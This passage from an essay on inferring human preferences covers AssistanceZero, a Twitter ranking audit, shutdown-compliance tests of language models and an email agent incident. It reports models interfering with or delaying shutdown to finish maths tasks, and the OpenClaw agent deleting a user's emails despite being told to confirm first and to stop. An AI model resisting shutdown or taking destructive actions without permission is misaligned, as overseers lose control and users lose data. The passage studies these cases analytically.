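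The assistant needed a human model to simulate the players it practised with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five real players, and the table shows three of the models. A lower prediction error means the model gave a higher probability to what people actually did.

| Simulated player | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
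| Imitates real players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates real players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, an error of 1.89 corresponds to a probability of about 15% for the player's actual move, and an error of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The nearly rational player was also much too fast, finishing 79% of the house in three minutes, when real players had finished 25%. Assistants that practised with reward-maximising players of this kind helped least when paired with other simulated players. These results are evidence against using noisy rationality as a default, at least for long tasks with thousands of possible moves. The assumption may work better for a choice between pressing a button and leaving it alone, but the study did not test that.

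For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the player that imitates and plans. They also trained two assistants by imitation. One learned to predict a player's next action and do it for them, like autocomplete. The other had the same training, then learned to copy an expert human assistant. With a simulated player, these two built 2.3% and 2.9% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. Working alone, the player needed 245 block moves, compared with about 240 with either imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero.

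The imitators might have copied the expert assistant better with more data, since it appeared in only half of the 18 recorded sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues also left reinforcement learning from human feedback out of the comparison because they found it hard to apply to the game. Developers commonly use this method to train chatbots after the imitation stage.

Sixteen people then built a house once for practice. After that, they built the same house alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5. The copying assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. People also needed significantly fewer block moves with AssistanceZero than alone.

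Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it built a wall too high and the player broke one or two blocks, it removed the other blocks at that height, whereas an assistant that took each correction literally would have left them in place. AssistanceZero treated the broken blocks as evidence about the whole wall. This is the third inference, from an intention about one block to a preference about the house.

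The player's preference was unusually easy to check because the researchers had drawn it on the screen. It was complete before the first move and never changed, whereas real builders often decide what they want as they go along. A player who breaks a block might dislike the wall, have changed her mind about the room or be looking for something underneath. The ratings don't show whether AssistanceZero fell short of the human expert because it misjudged the goal more often or because it made worse use of correct guesses.

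### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies draw inferences of this kind about millions of people. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) treated engagement as revealed preference by ranking tweets according to predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply, retweet or spend at least two minutes on a tweet.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users whether they wanted the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for them. The researchers recruited 806 people in the United States over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in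 random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

On average, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, and they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Both differences are small, but Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranking. Someone judging only by that behaviour would have concluded that users preferred the ranked tweets, including the political ones.

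The ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They expressed more hostility towards whichever political side the author opposed, and left readers feeling worse about their own political opponents. Angry replies may explain part of the mismatch. A user who writes one acts on purpose and means to answer the tweet, so the first two inferences hold, but she may still wish she had never seen it. If she does, a ranking that treats her reply as a request for more gets the third inference wrong. Time spent on a tweet is less clear evidence, because she may have put the phone down to answer the door, and the ranking would then count the interruption as reading.

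The audit can't show whether the company misread its users. A company that knew which tweets people wanted might still choose the ones that kept them on the site longer. That would be a failure of the fourth inference, or a deliberate decision not to serve the preference.

Stated preferences are an imperfect standard too. Milli and colleagues reranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated preferences and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. The experiment chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so it doesn't show what a platform could find by searching all posts for ones people say they want.

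The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. The study also covers only one ranking system at one point in time. It is good evidence that clicks and stated wishes differed there, but weaker evidence about social media in general.

Platforms often let users reject content with a button marked something like "Do not recommend". Milli and colleagues note that such signals are rare, which is one reason platforms still rely mainly on engagement. A shutdown system is in a similar position if it has years of ordinary behaviour to learn from and only a handful of button presses. The presses are clearer evidence, but the ordinary behaviour can easily outweigh them unless the designers give the button more weight.

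### A shutdown notice in the middle of a task

When a person tells a language model in words that it will be shut down, there is no button they could have bumped with an elbow or mistaken for a light switch. It can still be unclear to the model how the notice fits with its other instructions.

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a series of maths problems. One explanation was that the models had a drive to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda's interpretability team, examined a simpler explanation, that the instructions were unclear about what mattered most.

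The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models. The model had to request the problems one at a time and hand in all the answers at the end. With the third problem came a notice that its next request would shut the machine down. If it went ahead, it couldn't finish the job. The team changed the wording and counted how often the model made the request at once, generally over 1,000 runs:

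| What the instructions said | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the machine will then be wiped and given a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing about precedence, but the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

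The team counted any delay as non-compliance, even if the model only tried to hand in the answers it already had, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that the model fought shutdown in the other 93% of runs. They also tried the wording about precedence on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and saw no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each.

The last two rows of the table count against a survival drive. A model with an overriding drive to keep running should have objected when it learned that a newer model would replace it, and should have objected to being shut down after the task as well as during it. But Google DeepMind acknowledges that the much larger effect of the wording could be hiding a weak preference for staying on. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

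In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the notice meant somebody was about to shut the machine down. When it didn't comply, it wrote that it had to complete its main task or save its progress. The original instructions didn't specify whether the user would rather have the answers or an immediate shutdown, so the model had to infer this. On this account, the third inference failed, and the person who wrote the instructions was partly responsible.

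Alternatively, a model might know that the user wanted the shutdown and still put the task first until the instruction was forceful enough. This failure of the fourth inference would be more worrying, because almost any unfinished task gives an agent a reason to stay on. Clearer wording would produce the same improvement in both cases, so compliance rates can't be used to distinguish them. The model's reasoning favours the ambiguity explanation, though it also includes suggestions that the situation might be a trick or a puzzle. A model that thinks so is trying to guess what the puzzle's author wants.

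Palisade agreed that the models were probably trying to finish their tasks rather than to survive. But its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports that several of the thirteen models tested still sometimes resisted shutdown in more than 100,000 trials. Resistance depended on how clearly the instruction to allow shutdown was worded and where it appeared.

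Changes in wording that would make no difference to a person can thus change what a model does. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well in the same test than Google DeepMind's wording about precedence, but it doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. A designer could check the wording for a known conflict, but an agent with access to someone's files or email will meet conflicts that nobody wrote down.

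### An email agent that kept going

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, posted that an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) and other outlets relied on her account. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the case as an attempt to delete emails despite her commands to stop.

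According to TechBriefly, Yue had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her explanation, in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is that the real inbox was too large. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and when the text reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses earlier material so that it can continue.

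If the compressed version left out her instruction, the model had nothing to interpret, so none of the four inferences failed. The same is true when somebody cuts the wire behind a shutdown button. But Yue had also removed instructions to be proactive from the agent's settings beforehand, and thought she might have missed one. If she had, the agent may have had two conflicting instructions, as the models did in the maths test, and the third inference may have failed.

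It is even harder to explain why her attempts to stop the agent failed. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. Her messages may not have reached the model while it was busy, or it may have read them and carried on. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The apology shows that the agent could describe her wishes after the deletions, but not whether her messages were in the model's input while it was deleting. We can't tell which inference failed, or whether any did, without a log of the model's input text at each deletion.
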